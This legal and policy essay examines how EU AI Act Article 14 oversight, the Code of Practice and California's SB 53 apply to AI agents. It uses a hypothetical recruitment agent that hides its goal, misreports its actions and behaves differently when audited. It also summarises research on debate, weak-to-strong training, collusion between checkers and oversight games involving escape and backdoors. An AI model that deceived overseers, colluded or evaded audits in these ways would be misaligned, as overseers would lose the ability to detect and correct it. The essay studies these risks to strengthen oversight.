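The weakest premise is that the Act requires no evidence of honesty. In the consolidated text published by the European Commission, Article 14(1) provides that high-risk systems "shall be designed and developed in such a way" that people can effectively oversee them. If an agent behaves differently under audit and its overseers can't tell, they are not effectively overseeing it, and its provider has sold a system that breaches the article. On this reading, the law requires as much honesty as effective oversight needs rather than presupposing it, just as a law that requires accurate shop scales does not presuppose that scales are accurate.

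*Recital 73* supports this reading because it calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide when to intervene, and an agent that gives the recruiter false reasons for its rankings makes that decision harder. However, the recital calls for these mechanisms only "as appropriate", and its requirement that the system be responsive to its operator concerns obedience more than truthfulness.

Other parts of the Act do require general evidence. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of its system, and must assess in its technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs. After OpenAI's announcement, a company that builds a recruitment agent on a comparable model can hardly claim that false reports are unforeseeable. But the Act does not specifically require providers to test for them.

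It is less clear whether a provider breaches Article 14 if it tested competently for deception and found none. The Act's requirements apply in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the provider could argue that no accepted method would have exposed the fault. It could quote OpenAI, which wrote, according to Engadget, that it did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A regulator could cite the same statement to argue that such agents should not yet be ranking job applicants. The wording of Article 14(1) favours the regulator because it describes what people must be able to do with the system, not how hard the provider must try. No court has ruled on the question because the duty does not apply yet.

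If the regulator is right, the presupposition argument is wrong about what the law covers, because a dishonest system breaches the duty and so falls within it. But the overseer's legal right to an honest agent does not help her notice that hers is dishonest, so somebody else has to find the breach.

### Who would find the breach

The provider is the first to check the recruitment agent. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who checks a high-risk system before it goes on sale, in a process called *conformity assessment*. Providers assess their own systems for the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment. The Digital Omnibus has since amended the article, but Gardhouse and colleagues, who take the Omnibus into account, still describe self-assessment as the main route.

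*Annex VI* divides the self-assessment into three tasks:

- The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
- It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies with the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14.
- It verifies that the design and development process and the plan for monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

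None of these tasks expressly requires anyone to run the system. The documentation should contain the results of earlier tests, so the assessment is only as good as those tests. A provider can complete all three tasks in good faith even if its agent has misled it.

Biometric systems, such as those that match faces, can face a stricter check than the agent that ranks applicants, which nobody outside the company has to test. Before selling a biometric system, the provider must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation approved by a member state for such assessments, unless it has fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and monitors the quality system afterwards. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it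 can run its own.

The Commission can extend the stricter procedure to recruitment and the other listed uses without new legislation. It must consider how well self-assessment has prevented or minimised risks, and whether notified bodies can take on more work. A hidden fault would make self-assessment look more effective than it is, and so weaken the case for replacing it.

Gardhouse and colleagues list considerable powers that public authorities have once a system is on the market, including full access to documentation and datasets, access to source code under certain conditions, unannounced inspections, and the power to acquire samples and reverse-engineer them. EU market surveillance law lets authorities acquire these samples under a cover identity. If an agent behaves well when it recognises an inspector, this is the closest the law comes to testing it in ordinary use. An official could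 buy the agent as an ordinary company would, give it realistic work and compare the results with those the provider's documentation suggests.

Whether anyone will do so depends on whether someone suspects a problem and whether regulators have the staff to investigate. A rejected applicant can complain, but she has seen only one decision. An employee of the provider who has seen odd test results is a more promising source, and EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act. But few people are available to follow up such a report. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, and Gardhouse and colleagues think it is probably understaffed. National authorities, which supervise most high-risk systems, compete for the same specialists.

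### The draft European standard

In practice, many providers will work from a European standard rather than directly from Article 14. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. The standard's requirements may therefore matter more to a provider's engineers than the wording of the article.

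Part 1 of this standard, prEN 18229-1, was originally going to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. It now covers only logging, and human oversight has its own Part 3. The German standards institute, DIN, published the English draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and invited comments until 7 October 2026. Because it is still a draft, it does not yet create a presumption of conformity.

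The contents list that DIN has published includes clauses on how quickly an overseer has to react, on systems for which real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and on limits to residual risk where the deployer carries out the oversight measures. It has separate requirements for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving to a safe state. One clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 requires.

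These clauses are about overseers and their controls, and no heading mentions a system that misreports its actions or behaves differently under review. Headings are only a rough guide to a standard, and the clause on identifying risk scenarios would be a natural place for the subject. If that clause listed false reports by the system, every provider that followed the standard would have to address them. The provider would probably still decide how much evidence is enough. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that even the standard on accuracy, which is much easier to measure, gives metrics and methods but no required threshold.

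Compliance checklists have a similar gap. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares checklists with empirical testing and gives example items taken directly from Article 14. Such a list can confirm that an overseer has a stop button and training, but it has no item about honesty because the article has none. Adding one would not be enough, since no list can be complete. The paper also notes that it is unclear how often to reassess oversight once a system is in use.

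### Evidence that a system is honest with its overseers

An *alignment assessment* tests, usually before release, whether a model does what people intend, including whether it reports its actions truthfully and stays within its permissions. OpenAI's alignment assessment of GPT-6.1 Astra stopped a release. A company that builds a recruitment agent on another developer's model will often depend on that developer's results. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act requires too little disclosure from model developers to support hands-on oversight of agents, so the company may have to repeat many of the tests itself, without access to the model's internals.

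Suppose a company compares 3,000 of the agent's statements about its own actions with an independent log and finds none false. It can then be 95% confident that the true rate of false statements is below about 0.1% (3/*n* for *n* statements). If the rate were higher, a check of this size would find at least one false statement more than 95% of the time. An agent that makes 200,000 such statements a year could still make as many as 200 false ones. The limit also depends on the assumption in question, that the agent reports as truthfully at work as it did in the assessment.

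The employer can also test for that difference directly, without knowing the agent's goal. It takes 200 batches of real applications that the agent ranked in ordinary use, keeps the original rankings where the agent can't reach them, and submits the batches again with signs of an audit added. Suppose the agent's output varies a little by chance, so that when it ranks a batch again without such signs, it puts the same person first 90% of the time. If the audit signs make no difference, its first choice should match the original in about 180 batches, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. If it matches in only 150, the shortfall is about seven standard deviations, far more than chance can explain.

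An agent with a concealed wrong goal can't easily pass this test. If it repeats its everyday rankings, the auditors see applicants ranked by length of stay and can compare the result with an independent judgment of suitability. If it switches to ranking by suitability for the audit, the two sets of rankings differ. But new wording alone can change a language model's output, so the employer should also try irrelevant changes, such as a different account name, to rule out innocent causes. The test will miss an agent that reacts to a sign the auditors didn't think to include. It is also much harder to run on an agent that negotiates with people or changes files as it works, because nobody can present exactly the same situation twice.

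A *safety case* brings such results together as evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Anyone making a safety case has to explain why each piece of evidence supports the claim and what would undermine it, which a checklist doesn't require. For the recruitment agent, the claim might be that a trained recruiter can effectively oversee the ranking of applicants at this employer. The evidence might include the repeated batches, the share of planted errors she catches, and a trial of the stop control halfway through a task.

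In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several kinds of argument that a safety case for advanced AI could use. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a given harm, that controls would prevent the harm even if the system tried to cause it, or that the system can be trusted not to try. The developer can also rely on the judgment of other AI systems.

Only the argument from trustworthiness needs an honest system. The provider of the recruitment agent could argue from inability if it removed account names, dates and batch sizes from the input, so that the agent had little to help it recognise an audit. It could argue from control if separate software sent all messages and kept the log, and if a second recruiter ranked a random tenth of the batches without seeing the agent's results. Both arguments can succeed even if the agent would mislead people given the chance, so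 human oversight can work for systems that are not honest. But these measures, like containment in general, are better at preventing unauthorised actions than at ensuring a good ranking.

Safety cases can also fail through complacency. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case for the Nimrod fleet had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. A provider's staff could easily assume the same of an agent that has passed every test.

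An independent reader who can refuse approval offers some protection against this. Under the self-assessment route, the provider would put a safety case for the recruitment agent in its technical documentation. An authority could demand to see it, but nobody outside the company would have to read it before the agent went on sale.

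## Overseeing systems more capable than their overseers

An overseer who can refuse approval, whether she reads a safety case or watches the recruitment agent at work, can use that power well only if she can tell a good result from a bad one. Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable overseers to "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to "correctly interpret" its output. It is unclear what these phrases can require once the system is better at the task than the overseer.

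They do not require her to match the system. A nurse properly understands a blood analyser if she knows which samples it tends to misread, even if she can't count the cells herself. Likewise, the recruiter can know that the agent ranks career changers less reliably than people who have stayed in one trade. But somebody first had to find that weakness by comparing the agent's rankings with better ones. The fewer people who can produce better rankings, the less anyone can tell her about the agent's limitations.

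### Speed, volume and expertise

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers the legal roles of AI agents with "superhuman speed, scale, and smarts". An overseer can fall behind in all three respects. The system may act before she can react, produce more than she has time to read, and produce outputs that she couldn't tell were right however long she studied them.

| Gap | Delaying the action | Checking a sample | Adding staff |
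|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Works if the action can wait | Finds errors only afterwards | Helps little, since ten people react no faster than one |
| Volume | Doesn't reduce the reading | Measures the error rate, but leaves most errors in place | Works, at a price |
| Expertise | Allows time to consult someone else | Useless if she can't judge the sample | Works while somebody knows more than the system |

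Delaying an AI's action so that a person can review it works in recruitment, where a rejection can wait a day, but not in a self-driving car that has to brake. When there is too much output to review, people can check a sample. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 summaries of applicants a week. Checking them all, at three minutes each, would take about 13 full-time recruiters. If one recruiter checks a random 500 and finds 10 wrong, the employer can estimate an error rate of about 2% and be fairly confident that it lies between 1% and 3.7%. The employer can then decide whether to keep using the agent, but about 190 faulty summaries among the other 9,500 still go out uncorrected.

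Oversight is harder when the system has more expertise than its overseer. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the recollections of David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some thought its operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, but an expert with the power to override it would have had good reason to do so.

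Go players later learned from a successor program, AlphaGo Zero. It rediscovered the corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for its own, which top players now study. They could do this because every game has a winner and nobody doubted that the program's goal was to win. If the recruitment agent puts an unlikely applicant first, the recruiter has no final score to check the ranking against. It may reflect either an insight that she lacks or how long the applicant will probably stay.

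### When checking is easier than doing

A person can sometimes check work that she could not have done. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes most people several minutes, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes seconds. If a mathematician or a machine writes a proof in a formal language, a simple program can verify every step, however ingenious the proof is. Programmers check new software with a test suite, a collection of inputs with known correct outputs, although the suite covers only the cases somebody thought of.

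AI systems have advanced furthest on work of this kind, partly because developers can automatically reward correct answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of 120 abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-source model, solved 73.7% of 976 programming competition problems. Stronger models have appeared since. The paper calls creative writing and the design of scientific experiments "fuzzier" domains, where progress lags because results are harder to verify.

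Business strategy is harder still to check. If a company follows an AI system's plan to enter a new market, the result arrives years later, and nobody sees what a rival plan would have produced. Advice such as the recruitment agent's rankings has the same problem, because the employer never sees how the people it rejects would have performed. In a long research project, a mistake from the first week may affect everything after it, and repeating the work to find it could take as long as the project did. Kolt recounts that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, envisages systems that complete weeks-long tasks without supervision, but Kolt sees compelling reasons to doubt whether such systems are feasible or desirable.

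Checking each step of a model's reasoning can help. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites research in which feedback on each step of a mathematical argument trained models much better than feedback on the final answer alone. This works if someone can judge the individual steps, but a step such as "this applicant seems adaptable" is no easier to check than the ranking of applicants it supports.

### Debate between models

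*Scalable oversight* is the attempt to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. To test a method, researchers often choose a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts use the method to supervise the model, and researchers compare the results with the experts' answers. This arrangement, known as sandwiching, stops working once no expert is better than the model.

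The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge may settle a complicated question by checking the one point on which the debaters disagree. For example, if one model tells a recruiter that a *licenciatura* is a trade licence, and the other says it is a degree and cites the Portuguese register of degrees, the recruiter only needs to check the register.

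Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and a false one, in three short turns each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general subject. Across five experiments with 507 people, the main results were these:

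- After a debate, the share of individual judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.
- When a single model argued for one answer, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no significant change.
- When groups of judges voted, with some votes counting for more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate helped people judge between two statements, but their 57.6% accuracy was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. An employer could hardly rely on it to decide who gets a job. The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

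Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or an ARC puzzle, a second model criticise it, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only from the proposer, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where the critic did not help, judges checked less after hearing from it and took its disagreement as evidence in itself.

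The judge could be much less capable than the proposer. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the ARC puzzles by itself, a fifth as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it still judged the stronger model's answers better with a critic's help. The critic mainly helped the judge reject wrong answers. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so an organisation could omit the rebuttals. However, the study tested only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues do not claim that their result extends to questions without a checkable answer. They also note that critics sometimes invent faults.

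Developers can also use debate in training, by rewarding the model that persuades the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a format in which one model presents a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before a judge model decides. Carro and colleagues credit this work with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite a study in which debaters trained against a weaker judge became more accurate at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

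### Weak supervisors and strong models

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different approach. They used a small model as a stand-in for people and a much larger one as a stand-in for a future system more capable than people. The small model labelled examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels. They then compared it with a copy trained on correct labels. If *W* is the weak supervisor's accuracy, *S* the accuracy of the strong model trained on correct labels, and *T* its accuracy when trained on the weak labels, the share of the gap that it recovers is

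(T − W) / (S − W)

In an invented example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the correctly trained model 90%, and the model trained on weak labels 75%, that last model has recovered half the gap between the other two. In the real experiments, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises them, the strong model also did better than its supervisor but did not reach its full capability with simple training.

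The student can surpass its teacher because it already has much of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly indicate which task to apply it to. The method therefore offers some hope that people can train a system to do what they could not do themselves. Random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out, but a strong model can learn consistent ones as part of the task. For example, if recruiters who rate applicants always mark down career breaks, the model can learn that preference. The method doesn't give overseers a way to check whether the finished system has learned the right goal.

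### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly a weaker overseer loses control of a stronger system. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping or deceiving it. From the results, they gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess, for how well it plays each role. If the Guard's rating is *E*ᴳ and Houdini's is *E*ᴴ, the Guard's chance of winning is

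p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Eᴴ − Eᴳ)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

A model's general ability affects its rating differently in different games. Engels and colleagues assume that the rating stays flat until the model can play at all, rises with ability, and flattens again when the model can play no better. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two superintelligent players always draw. Tasks where ratings level off early are good for overseers, because a system gains no advantage from ability beyond that point.

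In two of the four oversight games, Debate and Wargames, Houdini's rating stayed roughly flat as general ability rose, while the Guard's went up. In Mafia and Backdoor Code, more capable models did better in both roles. The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseen model is 400 points ahead in general ability. Wargames still had the lowest success rate, because Houdini's flat rating was well above a much weaker Guard's.

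| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Oversight has almost no effect in Debate, even though its 51.7% success rate is far higher than the others, because a judge who picks sides at random succeeds half the time. In Backdoor Code, Houdini had to insert a fault that passed the program's original tests and gave a wrong result on one chosen input. The low success rate there is less discouraging than it seems, because more capable models won more often by producing more faults that worked, and these were no harder to spot than the working faults of weaker models.

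These estimates already include help from intermediate overseers. In *nested* oversight, people's trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. Suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both players have the same general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role. If the target system is 800 points ahead in general ability, overseeing it directly succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 0.76⁴, or about 33%, of the time. No other number of steps does better. If the game favours neither side at equal ability, intermediate steps don't help.

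These percentages are not forecasts for real systems, because the researchers instructed the models to deceive, and planning an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. The steps of a real chain would also depend on one another, so an error at the bottom could affect every overseer above it. The most important finding for Article 14 is that oversight generally succeeded less often as the capability gap grew. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews other evidence consistent with this trend, including an experiment in which planted backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models. A more capable system may therefore be harder to correct as well as harder to check.

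### AI checkers and natural persons

An employer with 10,000 summaries a week might have a second AI system check them and ask the recruiter to oversee the checker. Article 14(1) requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee the high-risk system, so the employer can't leave oversight entirely to software. But the same paragraph mentions interface tools, and Gaube and colleagues allow for technological support in their definition of human oversight. A checker that picks out 300 suspicious summaries for the recruiter to read is an elaborate version of the automatic warnings they describe.

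Whether this meets the duty depends on what she can still do to the agent, because the five powers in Article 14(4) all concern the high-risk system itself. She has those powers if the checker shows her the suspicious summaries with evidence she can verify, and she can override them or stop the agent. If all she sees is a green light indicating that the checker found no problems, she is overseeing the checker, and no natural person is overseeing the agent. The article's wording supports this distinction, though no court has yet considered it.

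*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that people write clauses to govern an AI agent, and that a learned component decide cases the clauses don't settle, based on how a responsible person settled earlier ones. The system records each decision and the version of the model that made it, and the responsible person can review and reverse the decision. Whether she can also detect faults, as Article 14(4)(a) requires, depends on how many decisions she reads and whether she would recognise a bad one.

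The question of alignment also applies to the checker. If the provider trained both the agent and the checker on managers' ratings from firms where good employees also stayed longest, both may favour people who will stay over people who will do good work, and the checker will approve the agent's worst rankings. This is more likely if the agent and checker are copies of one model. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research showing that language models recognise their own outputs and score them more highly than other models' outputs, and that agents can collude through hidden signals. It suggests running the checker on a different model. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority adopted the right one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

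Still, a checker's goal can be easier to test than the agent's. The checker has a narrower task and needs no power to act, and the employer can plant faults to see which ones it catches. The recruiter can also sample the summaries it passes. Suppose it passes 9,700 of the 10,000 summaries, and 2% of those are bad. If she reads 200 of them and recognises every bad one, the chance that she finds none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. If she recognises only half of the bad ones, the chance is about 13%, and if she can't recognise any, she will find none however many she reads.

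AI checkers can help a great deal with the speed and volume of an agent's work, because they reduce what a human overseer must review to a manageable amount. They narrow the expertise gap only if they give the overseer something she can verify, such as a page number or a contradiction between two documents. If she has to trust the checker's conclusions without verifying them, she relies on its goals as much as she previously relied on the agent's, and she is also exposed to automation bias towards both systems.

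### Whether to bar what people cannot oversee

If no person can effectively oversee a system even with such help, the plainest reading of Article 14(1) is that nobody may sell it for a high-risk use. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the five powers in paragraph 4 but not the requirement of effective oversight in paragraph 1. Some researchers would go further than the Act. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, and Baum and colleagues would postpone the use of high-risk agents that can't support the oversight they need.

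Providers also have an incentive to avoid effective oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it can be expensive and can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work by themselves. If regulators excused a provider whenever oversight was beyond human ability, providers could escape the duty by making their systems faster and harder to follow.

A bar based on effective oversight would apply to systems whose errors nobody can recognise in time to prevent serious harm. The usual objection to a bar is that it would keep out systems that do better than people, such as a scanner that could save lives by finding bleeding that radiologists miss. But a bar need not cover this scanner, because later scans and operations show whether it was right. Doctors can therefore oversee its performance over many patients even if they can't judge a single image as well as it does.

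Defenders of partial oversight reply that a weak check is better than none. *The Oversight Game* treats oversight as costly and claims to prove that, under certain structural conditions, minimizing it is compatible with safety guarantees. The draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on systems for which real-time intervention is technically infeasible, so its drafters evidently don't assume that every such system must stay off the market. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight is unachievable, but they warn that an overseer's mere presence can create an illusion of control.

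The value of a weak check depends mainly on whether the fault repeats. Suppose an overseer has a 10% chance of noticing a fault each time it appears, about the rate in the harder games that Engels and colleagues studied. If the fault appears 20 times and her chances are independent, she has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of noticing it at least once. That may be enough for a recruitment agent that favours people who will stay, provided she isn't blind to this kind of fault, because the employer can reopen most of the affected applications. If a fault could do irreversible harm the first time it appears, the same overseer has a 90% chance of missing it, and the case for barring the system is much stronger. Article 14(3) gives regulators some basis for treating the two systems differently, since the oversight it requires depends on a system's risks as well as its autonomy.

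## Loss-of-control rules for frontier models and the duties of deployers

An overseer who will probably miss a fault the first time it appears can't prevent irreversible harm from it, so someone else has to look for the fault before she starts work. For the most capable AI models, lawmakers have given part of that job to the developers. Unlike Article 14, the rules for developers name misalignment, deception and resistance to correction as dangers. The employer that uses the recruitment agent has different duties under Article 26, and the most important ones begin only when its staff notice that something is wrong.

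### Whether deployers must carry out the provider's oversight measures

According to *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, the employer must appoint a competent overseer, monitor the agent and suspend it if it seems to present a risk. The employer must also report any serious incident to the provider, any importer or distributor, and the authorities. If the recruiter sees nothing odd in the rankings, the employer has no reason to suspend the agent or report an incident.

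RTR also describes applicants' right under Article 86. An applicant rejected on the basis of the agent's output can demand a clear explanation of the agent's role and the main elements of the decision if she thinks the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. But the employer can explain only what it knows. If the agent conceals that it ranks applicants by expected length of stay, the employer may tell her in good faith that she lacked experience.

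Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that deployers need not carry out the oversight measures that providers specify, but the Act's other provisions make this hard to accept. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to contain the human oversight measures referred to in Article 14. Article 26 requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system in accordance with those instructions. A deployer that skips one of the oversight measures is therefore not following the instructions. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight, but this only lets them decide who does the work and how.

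Two further passages support this reading. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers* refers to the people a deployer assigns "to implement the instructions for use and human oversight". Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this assessment must cover the oversight measures implemented in accordance with the instructions, which would be a strange requirement if deployers were free to omit those measures.

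Gardhouse and colleagues' narrower doubt, whether the duty covers complex mechanisms, is more plausible. The employer has to take only "appropriate" measures, and much depends on how the provider words the instructions. If the instructions state that a second recruiter must rank a tenth of all batches without seeing the agent's results, an employer that never does this has disregarded a specific instruction. But a regulator has little to compare the employer's conduct with if the instructions state only that the employer should ensure adequate supervision. Providers have some reason to prefer the vaguer wording, since demanding instructions make a product harder to sell.

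Private employers also have less to document than public ones, because the impact assessment is compulsory only for public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain credit and insurance uses. A private company that ranks job applicants does not have to produce one, so it may never have to describe how it carries out the provider's measures. Once the high-risk duties apply, national authorities can fine a deployer that breaches Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, but they must first establish what the instructions required.

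### Employers that become providers

An employer might instead use a general-purpose agent to rank applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which the Commission would treat such an agent as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the rest of the material indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

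If the employer changes the agent's intended purpose so that it becomes a high-risk system, the employer becomes its provider and takes on the duties in Article 14. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must then disclose the agent's known limitations and failure modes and give the employer targeted access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use. An employer that ignores such a warning is therefore responsible for designing effective oversight, but has no right under this rule to the information it would need to investigate the agent's goal.

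### Misalignment as a named risk in the Code of Practice

The developer of the underlying model usually has more of that information than anyone else. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 details how they can do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

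Signatories must always assess the risk of *loss of control*, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible sources of this risk listed in the Code include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification. A separate list of *propensities*, or behavioural tendencies, includes collusion with other AI systems and acting without reasonable regard for the law. A developer therefore can't dismiss a model's goal as irrelevant just because the model has not yet harmed anyone.

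The Code's definition of deception closely fits the agent that conceals a wrong goal. It covers behaviour that systematically gives people false beliefs, such as when a model detects an evaluation and then underperforms or otherwise undermines oversight. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of such deception in their tests. They must also test the model with tools and supporting software similar to those it is likely to have when deployed.

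The Code also requires signatories to involve qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed assessment or they search early for evaluators and can't find any. The evaluators should receive adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version with its safety restrictions removed. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A recruiter who oversees a finished product will rarely have such access or that much time to test it.

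The developer must normally give the EU's AI Office a *Model Report* by the time it releases a model. In the report, the developer must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also specify how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow and how the model should rank conflicting instructions. Investigators can compare the model's behavior with that specification, but the recruiter may have no such standard for her agent.

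### What the Code leaves to the developer

A signatory to the Code may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria it sets itself. It must define measurable risk tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, and it "may additionally" include propensities. A signatory could therefore define its loss-of-control tiers by how long a model can work without help, and set no limit on how often the model misleads its testers. The Code also requires evaluations of "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and a signatory could argue from the "and/or" that capability tests are enough.

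Capabilities are a sensible place to start, because developers can measure them more easily than propensities and can base a safety case on a model's inability to evade control. But that argument fails once a model can evade control. The AI Office could then object to a framework that omitted propensities, because signatories agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

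The Code is also less specific about remedies than about dangers. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it does not discuss oversight protocols or emergency stops for the model. Its examples of safety measures include filtering training data, monitoring outputs and "other emerging safety mitigations", such as making a model's reasoning transparent. The appendix on security is more concrete and includes sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run models. But the purpose of those sandboxes is to stop a model from copying its own *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, elsewhere. A sandbox that does this may still fail to protect an outside company from the model.

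The duties behind the Code have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It enforces the Act, not the Code, so a company that hasn't signed the Code must show another way that it complies with the Act. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, out of 200 working on the whole Act.

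### California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk* and comply with it.

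A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
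- by evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition mentions human oversight only as something that is missing. The oversight would have to be meaningful to take a cyberattack outside the definition, so a developer could not do so merely by having an employee sit in front of a screen while it happened. SB 53 does not define "meaningful," so a court may have to decide whether someone who received alerts but had no time to react provided meaningful oversight.

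The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. This matters because staff may work with a company's most capable models for months before the public can. A large developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks.

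SB 53 requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It recognises four kinds:

- someone accesses, changes or removes a model's weights without authority, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
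- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

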